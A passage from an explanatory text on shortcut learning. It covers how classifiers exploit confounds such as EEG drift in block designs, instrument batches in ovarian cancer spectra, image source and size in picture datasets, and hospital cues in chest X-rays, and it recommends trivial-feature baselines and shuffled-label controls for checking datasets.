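The corresponding value was 52,676 for the offset across the whole picture and 2,500 for other patterns of ordinary pixels. Gradient descent therefore learns the border cue about 230 times more slowly than the whole-picture offset, and 11 times more slowly than any trace of shape in the rest of the picture.

Preparing the data differently can reverse this. Dividing each pixel by its standard deviation across the dataset, a common form of standardisation, gives the border cue an eigenvalue of about 53 and the other patterns an eigenvalue of 1. The model then learns the border cue about 53 times faster than anything in the picture itself, even though the cue is exactly as predictive as before.

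## Have constant offsets produced near-perfect results in real science?

Instruments can unintentionally add a constant offset to one class. An instrument's resting level changes with time and handling, so if researchers record each class at a different time, a classifier can separate the classes by the state of the instrument. This happened in a well-known study of brain recordings, as the researchers who ran it partly accept. It probably also happened in data from a group developing a blood test for ovarian cancer, though the evidence is less direct.

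### One block for each class

In 2017, Concetto Spampinato and colleagues reported that a neural network could tell which of 40 classes of object a person was looking at from EEG (electroencephalography), a recording of small voltages from electrodes on the scalp. The network was right 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. The best earlier result they cited was 29 per cent with 12 classes.

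*Training on the test set?* (Li, Johansen and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the experiment. Six people had each viewed 2,000 photographs for half a second apiece while 128 electrodes recorded voltages every millisecond. The 50 photographs of each class appeared consecutively in one 25-second block, followed by 10 seconds of blank screen.

Spampinato's group tested its network on photographs the network had not trained on. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020) reports that the group used 80 per cent of the photographs for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing, and kept all six people's responses to a photograph in the same part of the split. But each block of 50 photographs supplied about 40 training examples and 5 test examples, so for almost every test example, the network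 had trained on another example recorded half a second earlier or later.

This matters because EEG voltages drift. Electrical potentials in the skin, among other things, slowly raise or lower the reading at each electrode. The voltage at electrode $j$ and time $t$ can be written as

$$x_j(t) = b_j(t) + s_j(t),$$

where $b_j$ is a slowly changing resting level and $s_j$ is faster activity, including any response to the photograph. If $b_j$ hardly changes in 25 seconds, each block has its own resting level at each electrode, which makes a pattern of 128 numbers. Each person saw each class in only one block, so this pattern is a class-dependent offset. Suppose one electrode rests near 10 microvolts while someone looks at canoes and near 16 while the same person looks at parachutes. A classifier can then tell canoes from parachutes without any information about what the person saw. Even a small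 drift would be enough if the readings within a block varied little, as with the offset in a blank border.

### One millisecond of signal

Li and colleagues first ran the program that Spampinato's group had released, and it scored 93.7 per cent on the released data, somewhat more than the paper had reported. They then gave the network only a single millisecond of data, one reading from each electrode, taken at a random moment while the photograph was on the screen. Accuracy was still 92.9 per cent, so the network could not have been relying on changes in the brain's response over time. It might still have detected a steady response to the kind of object, and ruling that out required other tests.

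For one of these tests, they trained on five people and tested on the sixth, so that no block contributed to both training and testing. They also made new recordings of one volunteer, who viewed the same 2,000 photographs twice, once in blocks of a single class and once in random order. The random-order recording still had 40 blocks of 50 photographs with pauses in between, but each block mixed the classes. In a final test, they deliberately mislabelled the random-order recordings, assigning one class to all the photographs in the first block, another class to all those in the second, and so on.

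The table shows the results for the original network and for a linear support vector machine, which classifies by weighted totals of the readings:

| Recordings and test | Original network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, original split | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Original data, one millisecond | 92.9% | 90.3% |
| Original data, one person held out | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| New data, one class per block | 63.1% | 100.0% |
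| New data, random order | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| New data, random order, false block labels | 76.7% | 100.0% |

The results with false labels are the strongest evidence. The photographs in a block had nothing in common except when the volunteer saw them, yet the linear classifier identified the block every time. With the true labels, accuracy on the same recordings was at chance. The state of the recording during a block was therefore enough for a perfect score, and these classifiers found no usable trace of the objects.

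Li and colleagues also applied a high-pass filter, which removes slow changes from a signal, much as the Laplacian in the Philco tank detector removed uniform brightness. On the original data, removing everything slower than 5 cycles a second lowered the network's accuracy from about 93 to 29.7 per cent. With a cut-off of 14 cycles a second, accuracy was 32.4 per cent, so removing the slowest changes accounted for nearly all of the loss. The 2017 paper said the researchers had already applied such a filter, but Spampinato later told Li's group by email that this was a misprint.

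The 2017 paper also described an image classifier guided by the network's internal codes for brain activity. Li and colleagues replaced these codes with random numbers that were similar for photographs of the same class. Their classifier still sorted photographs of 30 other kinds of object with 95.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 94.9 per cent without any codes. The image classifier would therefore have worked equally well with codes unrelated to brain activity, so its success could not confirm that the EEG results were sound.

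### The reply

Palazzo and colleagues accepted that drift had inflated the 2017 result and that they should have filtered the signal, but they denied that drift explained the whole result. When they kept only activity between 55 and 95 cycles a second, their newer network classified 48.8 per cent of the original test examples correctly. The 2017 network scored 21.8 per cent on the same filtered data. Both figures are far above the 2.5 per cent expected from guessing.

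They used the blank screens between blocks to check whether drift could explain what remained. If a network recognises the time of a recording, it should assign a blank interval to the class shown just before or just after it. Guessing would produce one of these two answers 5 per cent of the time. Four networks did so between 4.5 and 8.1 per cent of the time, which suggests that drift had little influence. But the test assumes that whatever identifies a block continues when the photographs stop. Muscle tension or attention could change at that moment, removing a cue that had helped the networks during the block.

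Palazzo and colleagues also criticised the new recordings. The critics' volunteers watched for over 23 minutes, apparently without a break, while the original participants had rested after sessions of about four minutes. People who are bored for that long stop paying attention, so their responses to the photographs weaken while the drift continues. Random order is also a problem because the brain may still be responding to one photograph when the next appears. They also objected that the critics had analysed each person separately. Drift differs between people, so it should be harder for a network trained on everyone together to exploit.

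Their own random-order recordings partly support them. With false block labels and the 55–95 filter, accuracy was at most 11.4 per cent, far below the critics' results. But their networks also scored at chance with the true labels, which they attributed to the random order itself. Both groups failed to identify objects when the order was random, but they disagreed about whether the order had removed a false cue or a real response.

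The network had trained on examples with almost the same resting levels and the same label as the test examples. For a classifier that uses drift, this has much the same effect as training on the test examples themselves. No test example was in the training set, however, so the objection to the title *Training on the test set?* is fair if the title is taken literally.

### Can a filter remove the block?

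A high-pass filter removes a constant voltage, but it doesn't remove slow changes in the strength of fast activity. For example, a person's muscles may be tenser in one block than in another. If fast activity is stronger throughout the parachute block, a network can use this offset in strength as a cue even after the filter has set the average voltage to zero.

Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2022) argued for this reason in *Confounds in the Data* that no filter could repair the experiment. They wrote that filtering reduced every classifier's accuracy on block recordings to chance, but one convolutional network still scored between 31 and 71 per cent, which supports their argument better than their summary does. On filtered random-order recordings with false block labels, the same network scored between 19 and 84 per cent, depending on the person. This suggests that, at least in those recordings,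 the network could identify a block from fast activity.

The most direct test is to hold out whole blocks, so that a network must recognise a class in a block it has never seen. The original data do not allow this within one person, because each person saw each class in only one block. Li and colleagues therefore held out a whole person, but this also tested whether brain signals transfer between people, and Palazzo and colleagues could reply that EEG differs greatly from person to person. When Ahmed and colleagues applied the same test to Palazzo's newer network, its accuracy fell from 65.0 to 2.6 per cent, but differences between people could explain that result too.

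Ahmed and colleagues avoided the problem by recording one volunteer in three full runs, the third with the classes in a different order. When they trained on either of the first two runs and tested on the third, or the reverse, Palazzo's network scored between 1.9 and 2.9 per cent. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 6 to 7 per cent on the unfiltered signals, slightly better than chance. This is good evidence that the networks had learned to recognise blocks rather than objects, though it comes from a single person.

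Some classifiers did much better when two runs used the same order of classes, even though the test blocks were new. The best result on unfiltered signals was 42.3 per cent. The signals apparently change in similar ways over the course of each run, perhaps because people tire or electrodes settle. Holding out whole blocks is therefore not enough if every run presents the classes in the same order.

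### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The critics published a further comment in 2023, and Palazzo's group published a rebuttal in 2024. Researchers kept using the dataset, and by 2025 published accuracies for Palazzo's network on it ranged from chance to 74.5 per cent, according to Abdelmagid, Yusuf and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroStream*. Some of this spread may be luck, because when Abdelmagid's group trained the network three times on one filtered version of the data, changing only the random starting weights, it scored 44.6, 45.0 and 20.4 per cent.

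Abdelmagid and colleagues built a new network that reached 71.25 per cent accuracy using activity between 55 and 95 cycles a second. This was on an ordinary held-out test, with examples from the same blocks in the training set. Accuracy fell below 1 per cent when they instead held out 40 of the 240 combinations of person and class, although the network had trained on every person and every class.

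A network that recognises people and blocks would be expected to score below chance. It would match a held-out recording to the most similar training block from the same person. All of that person's training blocks had a different class from the held-out one, so the answer would always be wrong. The result shows that 71.25 per cent cannot be taken as the accuracy of reading objects from brain activity. It does not prove that the recordings contain no response to objects, because a response that differs between people would also fail to transfer.

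They also used broader labels that one of them, Fares, had proposed in 2025. These labels grouped photographs from several original classes by features such as theme or dominant colour, so each label covered several blocks. With ten such labels and the same fast activity, the network scored 54.0 per cent. When the researchers held out all the blocks of the tested classes, it scored 22.0 per cent, slightly less than the 22.9 per cent from always giving the most common label. The relabelled data covered only about a fifth of the photographs, which limits what this can show about weak responses.

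Even so, Abdelmagid and colleagues do not dismiss block designs. They regard the mental state that a block of similar pictures produces as a real task-related signal, though different from a response to each picture. A network that detects this state has succeeded only if the state was the intended feature, but using the skin's resting voltage would be a shortcut either way.

It may still be possible to classify objects from EEG when images are shown in random order. Rehman, Anwer and colleagues (2024) reported 33.17 per cent accuracy for 40 classes in random order in *Decoding Brain Signals from Rapid-Event EEG for Visual Analysis Using Deep Learning*, compared with an earlier best of 17.6 per cent. Their data came from 40,000 photographs, each shown for two seconds with a one-second pause, which gave the brain more time to respond and return to rest. If others can reproduce this figure,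 EEG does contain usable information about objects, but that would not show that the networks trained on the 2017 recordings had found any.

### A cancer test and an implausible mass

A similar dispute had begun more than a decade earlier over a blood test for ovarian cancer, which doctors often find too late. In *The Lancet* in 2002, Emanuel Petricoin and colleagues reported that a pattern of proteins in blood serum could identify the cancer, even at an early stage. They trained a program on samples from 50 women with the cancer and 50 without, then tested it on another 50 of each. It correctly classified all 50 cancers and 47 of the 50 controls, and classified all 16 samples from women with benign disease as belonging to neither group.

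The data came from a mass spectrometer, in which a laser knocks proteins off a coated chip, an electric field accelerates them down a tube, and a detector records when they arrive. Lighter particles arrive sooner, so the machine can convert flight time into a mass-to-charge ratio, written $m/z$. Each sample gives a spectrum of 15,154 intensities, one for each $m/z$ value. Petricoin's program searched for small sets of $m/z$ values that together separated cancers from controls.

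The group posted these data and two later datasets online. Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, found the clearest problem in the third dataset, which contained new samples from 162 women with cancer and 91 without. The intensity at a single value, $m/z$ 435.46, classified 238 of the 253 samples correctly, while always answering "cancer" would have classified 162 correctly. The class averages at this value differed by about 2.9 standard deviations. With that difference, the earlier formula for a single feature predicts about 18 errors, close to the 15 they found.

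Two other values, $m/z$ 2.79 and 245.2, separated all 253 samples with a straight line. Both lie in a region where the spectrum is mostly noise from the instrument and from the chemical that absorbs the laser's energy. On this scale, a hydrogen atom has a mass of about 1 and a protein typically thousands, so no protein could produce a reading at 2.79. The detector may not have been recording stably that early in the ions' flight.

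Cancer cannot change the electronic noise of a machine, and chance could hardly separate so many samples perfectly. Baggerly and colleagues concluded that the laboratory must have processed the two groups differently. It might, for example, have run them on different days or adjusted the machine in between. A change in the machine or in sample preparation can affect the whole spectrum, not just the noise region, so Baggerly and colleagues also distrusted the good separators they found at higher masses.

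In the first dataset, the spectra from benign disease looked nothing like the other spectra but closely resembled those in the second dataset, for which the group had run the same samples on another type of chip. Benign disease did not stand out on that second chip. The laboratory had probably changed its procedure before it finished the first experiment, so the program's perfect score on benign disease may have come from recognising that change.

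Baggerly and colleagues could not show that a similar fault explained why 97 of 100 cancers and controls were classified correctly. They could not reproduce the original analysis because the posted version of the first dataset had undergone baseline subtraction, which removes an estimate of the background from each spectrum and cannot be reversed. They could show only that the reported patterns did not carry over between datasets. The five values chosen in the second dataset failed to separate the groups in the third, although both experiments used the same type of chip.

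### What Petricoin's group replied

Petricoin's group replied in an article about the "producers" and "consumers" of data. Baggerly's 2004 lecture slides, *Reproducibility of SELDI/MALDI Spectra*, summarise the reply from the critics' side. The group argued that nobody should use values below $m/z$ 1084, the lowest mass with which they had calibrated the machine. They also said that the difference at 2.79 had to be real biology, not bias, because they had mixed cases and controls on the same chips and the operators did not know which was which. They added that faults in the third dataset would not necessarily affect the first two, and that their newer work used a better instrument.

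The argument about low masses is weak. The group itself had reported 17 values as important in the three datasets, and 8 of them were below 1084, including the two that contributed most to the classification in the third. If readings in this region are too unreliable for classification, they are also poor evidence of biology.

The claim about mixing is more serious, since proper mixing would rule out most differences in handling. Baggerly checked the names of the data files. Among files from June 2002, the cancer samples he listed had numbers from 430 to 465, and the controls had numbers from 382 to 405. These separate ranges suggest that the laboratory ran the groups separately. When he plotted the noise in run order, it also appeared to change in batches of 12, the number of chips the processing equipment held. File numbers are indirect evidence, but they fit the pattern in the noise better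 than random mixing does.

Petricoin's group also cited a 2003 paper by Zhu and co-authors in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had found 18 values that separated cancers from controls in both the second and third datasets. Baggerly found that at 13 of these values, the group with the higher intensity in one dataset had the lower intensity in the other. A protein that is more abundant in women with cancer should still be more abundant in them when the laboratory repeats the experiment. The masses were also wrong by different amounts, about 4 per cent in the second dataset and 2.6 per cent in the third, so the same nominal value probably referred to different proteins.

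Baggerly, Morris and two co-authors published this criticism in the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute* in 2005. They concluded that the pattern behind the apparent agreement was biologically implausible, and that the method, when applied properly, did no better than chance on the later dataset.

Baggerly's slides also describe similar problems in spectra that researchers at Duke University collected from 24 people with lung cancer and 17 controls. About half the controls differed from all the other samples because their spectra had peaks at multiples of $m/z$ 180.6, probably from a contaminating polymer. A classifier could have used these peaks to identify those controls. Roughly half of all the spectra also contained a regular wave from the mains electricity.

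### What exposed the faults

Both groups took the usual precaution of testing on held-out examples. Petricoin's group kept half its cancers and controls for testing, and Spampinato's group made sure the test photographs were new. But both groups split their data by individual example, while the cues were shared across whole recording sessions. Examples from the same session, with the same cue, were therefore in both the training and test sets.

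In both cases, critics exposed the problem by giving a classifier information that should have been useless. Classifiers could still identify an object from a single millisecond of a brain recording, and a cancer from the intensity at a mass too small for any protein. Like the notes in the corner of the Bach scores, these results show only that a model could have used the cue. The evidence that a model did use it is stronger for the brain recordings, because Li and colleagues were able to run the original network, and its accuracy fell when they filtered out the drift.

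A better split cannot fully fix either dataset. If each person saw each class only once, or a laboratory ran all its cancer samples after its controls, the effects of class and session cannot be distinguished in the data. Separating them requires new measurements with the classes in mixed order.

The critics could find these faults only because the original researchers had shared their data. Baggerly and colleagues praised the design of the first ovarian cancer study, which used separate validation samples, and wrote that they would probably have supported its publication. They came to doubt it when they compared it with later experiments that Petricoin's group had also posted.

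## How much do brightness and image source give away in picture datasets?

The brain recordings and the blood spectra each came from a single laboratory, where a small change in an instrument could be noticeable. Ordinary picture collections come from many cameras and places, so a difference in brightness between two collections is harder to detect among the much greater variation in the pictures. Researchers have measured how much such differences reveal by training networks to guess which dataset a picture came from.

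### Name that dataset

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced this task in 2011 as "Name That Dataset". If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, nobody could do better than chance. Their classifier did much better on 12 datasets then in wide use. The differences between datasets also mattered in practice. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, a car classifier trained on one of them, ImageNet, scored 57 per cent on ImageNet's cars and 36 per cent on those in another dataset.

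Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with far larger collections. Their main test used YFCC (100 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million captioned pictures from the internet) and DataComp (a billion captioned pictures from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages). After training on a million pictures from each, a network identified the dataset that new pictures came from with 84.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Across every combination of three datasets from a list of six, accuracy ranged from 62.8 to 92.7 per cent. It was lowest for a combination in which two of the three datasets came from Common Crawl.

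As a control, Liu and He split one dataset at random into several pretend datasets. A network could only memorise which picture belonged where, and this became harder as they added pictures. With real datasets, more training pictures raised accuracy on new pictures, so the network must have found real differences between the datasets.

### One dataset is darker

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, tried to identify those differences. They altered all the pictures so that only one kind of information remained, trained a new network on the altered pictures, and measured how often it still identified the source. On unaltered pictures, their network scored 82.0 per cent, slightly less than Liu and He's because it had less training.

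| What remained of each picture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in greyscale | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth of each point in the scene | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only, in greyscale | 70.4% |
| A map of object types | 69.8% |
| A paragraph of text describing the picture | 66.1% |
| All pixels, shuffled in the same order for every picture | 58.5% |
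| All pixels, shuffled in a random order | 52.2% |
| Mean colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

For the mean-colour test, Zeng and colleagues replaced each picture with a flat colour made from its average red, green and blue values, the colour equivalent of mean intensity. The network did 15 points better than chance, largely because YFCC's pictures are much darker than the others. It often confused CC with DataComp, whose average colours are similar. YFCC's darkness was also an unreliable clue, since a network that identified YFCC perfectly and guessed between the other two would have scored 66.7 per cent.

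Randomly shuffling a picture's pixels keeps their colours but destroys their arrangement. Accuracy on these shuffled pictures was less than 4 points higher than with the mean colour. It was slightly higher again when every picture was shuffled in the same order, probably because each position still corresponded to a fixed place in the original. A network could learn, for example, that the top of the picture tends to be bright. When the researchers shuffled blocks of 16 by 16 pixels instead of single pixels, accuracy returned almost to 82 per cent, so small patches contain most of the information the network needs.

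The network depends little on brightness, as the test with fine detail shows. The filter used in that test removes any constant added to the whole picture, as the Laplacian did in the Philco tank detector, yet it lowered accuracy by less than 3 points. Mean colour is therefore informative about a picture's source, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for identifying that source.

The percentages can't be added because the kinds of information overlap. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the datasets differ mainly in what their pictures show and in the shapes and layout of the scenes. For instance, YFCC has many outdoor scenes, and DataComp has many digital graphics.

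### Content or picture size?

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute that the network's success reflects differences in content. They noticed that the typical size of the original pictures differs between datasets. Researchers resize all pictures to the same size before training, but this leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. A network could use these traces as a shortcut.

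To test this, they gave networks trained on the three datasets 1,000 computer-generated textures with no content. When the textures were originally 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75–83 per cent of them to DataComp. When they were 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, about half went to CC. The researchers then shrank all the real pictures to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging them to the usual 224 by 224, which hides many of the traces of their original size. Accuracy fell from 84–87 per cent to 68–72 per cent. Some of that fall may come from the loss of real detail, but the networks were clearly using size, because the textures had no content to go by.

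Saleknia and Sabokrou also had a computer group the pictures by content, without using the dataset labels. The three groups matched the three datasets only 47 per cent of the time. They take this as a sign that the datasets differ little in content, and point out that 20 experts in Liu and He's study averaged only 45.4 per cent at naming a picture's dataset. But this kind of grouping follows the largest differences between pictures, such as people versus landscapes, and can miss a smaller difference that a trained classifier would use reliably.

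The test with written descriptions is the best evidence that the datasets differ in content, because a paragraph of text carries few traces of resizing. Accuracy in that test was still 66.1 per cent. Picture size probably explains much of the gap between that figure and 82 per cent, and it may also have raised accuracy in some of the other tests.

### Naming chest X-ray datasets

The sources of chest X-rays are easier to tell apart, even though the images all show the same part of the body in shades of grey. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to distinguish four large public collections, three from the United States and one from Spain. They reported *F1 scores*, which combine *precision*, the share of the pictures given a label that belong to that class, and *recall*, the share of the pictures in a class that the classifier finds. A perfect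 F1 score is 100 per cent, and guessing among four equal classes gives about 25 per cent.

To guard against easy cues, Dack and Dai saved all the pictures in the same format and size, cropped them to the lungs, and blacked out the top corners, where hospitals often place markers. They also standardised each picture separately to give them all the same mean and standard deviation, so a rule based on mean intensity could not have worked. Their best network still scored 99.28 per cent. It scored 98.96 per cent when given only the heart, lungs and nearby vessels, and 88.62 per cent when given only thin white outlines of the organs.

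The outlines contain no brightness information from the X-ray, so that result must come from the shape, size or position of the organs. Dack and Dai suggest that the groups of patients may differ in ways that the datasets do not record. The results for the other pictures could also come from traces of earlier processing. The Spanish pictures were originally smaller than the rest, and two of the collections had been stored in a different file format. Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiments show that converting everything to one size and format does not remove these traces.

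### From the hospital to the diagnosis

Recognising the source of an X-ray is harmless unless some sources have a higher proportion of sick patients than others, in which case the source becomes a shortcut for diagnosis. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied this with X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2 per cent of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent at the NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for at least 99.95 per cent of the test X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

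The researchers measured diagnosis by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a classifier ignores the patient and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. If a share $a$ of the pneumonia X-rays and a share $b$ of the others come from Mount Sinai, then

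$$\text{AUC} = a(1-b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(ab + (1-a)(1-b)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + a - b).$$

In the combined data, $a$ was about 0.915 and $b$ about 0.201, which gives an AUC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule of this kind on their test set.

A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, so the 0.931 came partly from comparing patients between the two hospitals.

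These hospitals also differ in their patients and in how they label X-rays, so Zech and colleagues built five artificial datasets that differed only in how pneumonia was divided between the two hospitals. Each had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 per cent. The second column applies the formula above to each dataset:

| Pneumonia rate (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC from the hospital alone | Network, same hospitals | Network, Indiana |
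|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network seemed to perform, but its scores in Indiana were lower than with balanced data. The Indiana figures are uncertain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap between internal and external scores was statistically significant in all four unbalanced datasets and absent in the balanced one.

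Using a single hospital would not necessarily have removed the problem. A network correctly identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or an inpatient ward for all 6,254 test pictures. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 per cent) than in the emergency department (32.8 per cent). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency pictures with black and white reversed, so that air looked white. The researchers noticed this crude brightness cue only when they looked through the pictures by hand. The emergency pictures also had distinctive text, so the network may have been able to tell the departments apart without the reversal.

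### When every sick patient comes from somewhere else

In 2020, researchers rushing to detect COVID-19 often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. In the formula, this makes $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so recognising the source gives a perfect AUC of 1. Joseph Janizek, a researcher who studied the problem, told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that this lets a system "just learn to recognize datasets".

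Janizek and two colleagues reproduced such a dataset for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the more than 112,000 negative ones came from the NIH. Networks trained on this dataset did very well on held-out X-rays but lost half of their performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data showed a similar drop when tested on the first dataset. Both classes in the Spanish data came from the same region, but the negatives all came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups dated from different periods.

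The X-rays differed in border brightness and in the small markers that show the patient's left or right side. When the researchers swapped these markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose about a million-fold. The marker has nothing to do with the lungs, so this is direct evidence that the network was using a shortcut.

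### Hiding everything except the lungs

An obvious remedy is to black out everything outside the lungs. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, tried this with four standard networks and two datasets. COVIDxB8 took its positive and negative X-rays from different online collections, while BIMCV took both from the same group of 11 medical centres in Spain. For each network, the external test used the other dataset. The table gives precision and recall for COVID-19 with one of the networks, ResNet50:

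| Training data | Pictures | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDxB8 (separate sources) | whole | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.48 |
| COVIDxB8 (separate sources) | lungs only | 0.97 / 0.87 | 0.63 / 0.64 |
| BIMCV (shared source) | whole | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.58 / 0.62 |
| BIMCV (shared source) | lungs only | 0.67 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.64 |

With separate sources, precision after masking stayed close to perfect on the internal test and poor on the external one, so the shortcut was still present inside the lungs. With a shared source, the scores were mediocre everywhere, which is probably closer to the networks' real ability. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report similarly modest results for a COVID-19 classifier trained at a single institution, with an AUC of 0.76 on its own test set and 0.67 on a second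 set from the same institution.

Dhont and colleagues also trained networks on whole X-rays with one class from each dataset, then tested them with the sources reversed. Networks trained with BIMCV negatives found only 4 to 8 per cent of the COVID-19 cases from BIMCV. Networks trained with BIMCV positives had a recall of 42 to 80 per cent, but their precision figures imply that they labelled more than 90 per cent of the BIMCV negatives as COVID-19. In both tests, the networks gave most BIMCV X-rays the label that BIMCV X-rays had carried in training.

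Dhont and colleagues concluded from the masking that the cue was a difference in overall pixel values, such as contrast or noise, and not text or symbols. Masking rules out text outside the lungs, but it doesn't show that the cue was brightness. The researchers had also applied histogram equalisation, which spreads each picture's grey levels evenly across the scale and so gives whole pictures nearly the same mean. The lungs could still have differed in brightness relative to the rest of the chest, but they could also have differed in sharpness or shape. Dack and Dai's results with outlines show how much shape alone can reveal.

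### Beans, beer and knees

Medical pictures also contain enough incidental information to predict things that no doctor would look for. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Neither habit plausibly shows in a knee, and the researchers linked the predictions to other variables that can be detected from the X-rays, such as the clinic where they were taken.

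These scores are far from perfect because people at every clinic differ in what they eat and drink. They are still high enough that similar scores for the risk of some disease could pass for a discovery, because predicting a disease might not look obviously absurd, as predicting beans does.

### Bubbles in the alcohol

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich described a much more complete leak, in an account that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes. His project aimed to recognise 54 classes of insect. The specimens were in vials, boxed by class, and students photographed one box at a time. They photographed the insects in alcohol, where bubbles formed that differed from day to day. The classifier was "surprisingly good", but a heatmap of the parts of the picture it used showed that it relied on the bubbles, not the insects.

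Dietterich's account is an informal recollection and gives no accuracy figures, but it is better evidence than the tank story because he was describing a mistake in his own project. The same essay mentions a 2017 competition to identify fish in photographs, where a network could predict the kind of fish from the boat where the picture was taken.

Correcting the brightness of the insect photographs would not have removed the bubbles. Dietterich advised randomising the order even when you don't know what might go wrong. If the students had drawn vials from all the boxes in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many kinds of insect and been almost useless for predicting the class.

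The number of pictures matters less than how the classes are spread across the sources. YFCC, CC and DataComp have more than a billion pictures between them, and a network can usually tell which one a picture came from. But all three contain both cats and dogs, so knowing the source does little to help a classifier tell which animal is in the picture. In Dietterich's collection, each box held a single class, so a classifier could identify the insect from the day's bubbles alone.

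## How can a dataset be checked before a model is trained on it?

Someone who downloads a finished dataset can't follow Dietterich's advice to photograph specimens in random order, but they can easily test the dataset by giving a classifier input that should not be enough for the task. If the classifier can tell mugs from bowls without seeing the objects, the dataset contains some other cue.

### One number per picture

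A *trivial-feature baseline* is a simple classifier that is given only features that should not be enough for the task. For pictures, these are usually the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of the pixel values, the histogram (a count of the pixels at each grey level), the file size, and the width and height. The classifier can be a single threshold, or logistic regression if it uses several features, and either takes minutes to run. Zeng and colleagues used mean colour in such a baseline.

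These features reveal different faults. A constant offset or a longer exposure changes the mean, and a change in contrast changes the variance. An offset in a black border hardly changes the mean but can show up in the minimum. File size and dimensions often indicate where a picture came from. A histogram is useful when one class contains both the darkest and the brightest pictures, because no single threshold on the mean can then separate the classes.

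A baseline that used only one number exposed a fault in ASVspoof, a series of public datasets for detecting *spoofed speech*, which is computer-generated or altered speech that imitates a real person. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed that the genuine recordings tended to have longer silences at the start and end. Models given only the length of the opening silence were up to 85 per cent accurate, with an *equal error rate* of 15.1 per cent. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects genuine recordings as often as it accepts fakes. Guessing gives 50 per cent.

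Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, recommend designing datasets so that a classifier given only an irrelevant feature has an equal error rate of 50 per cent, which is chance level. On the 2019 ASVspoof data, the estimated noise level alone gave an equal error rate of 34.1 per cent, and the proportion of each recording without speech gave 20.5 per cent.

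### Reading a baseline of 97 per cent

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dataset contains 2,500 mugs and 2,500 bowls, and that 1,000 of the pictures, half of each, form the held-out test. A large network scores 99 per cent on them. A threshold on mean intensity, chosen using the other 4,000 pictures, scores 97 per cent. For an accuracy $\hat{p}$ on $n$ independent pictures, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

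$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.97 \pm 0.011.$$

The baseline's true accuracy is therefore probably between 95.9 and 98.1 per cent, far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If the classes were unequal in size, the best guessing strategy would be to always name the largest class, so the baseline would be compared with that class's share of the examples.

A *shuffled-label control* checks the procedure itself. The tester assigns the labels to the pictures at random, then repeats every step. Accuracy should be between about 47 and 53 per cent in 95 of 100 repeats. The tester has to shuffle the test labels as well as the training labels. If only the training labels are shuffled, the threshold is arbitrary, and by chance it can still separate the true classes well or misclassify nearly all the pictures.

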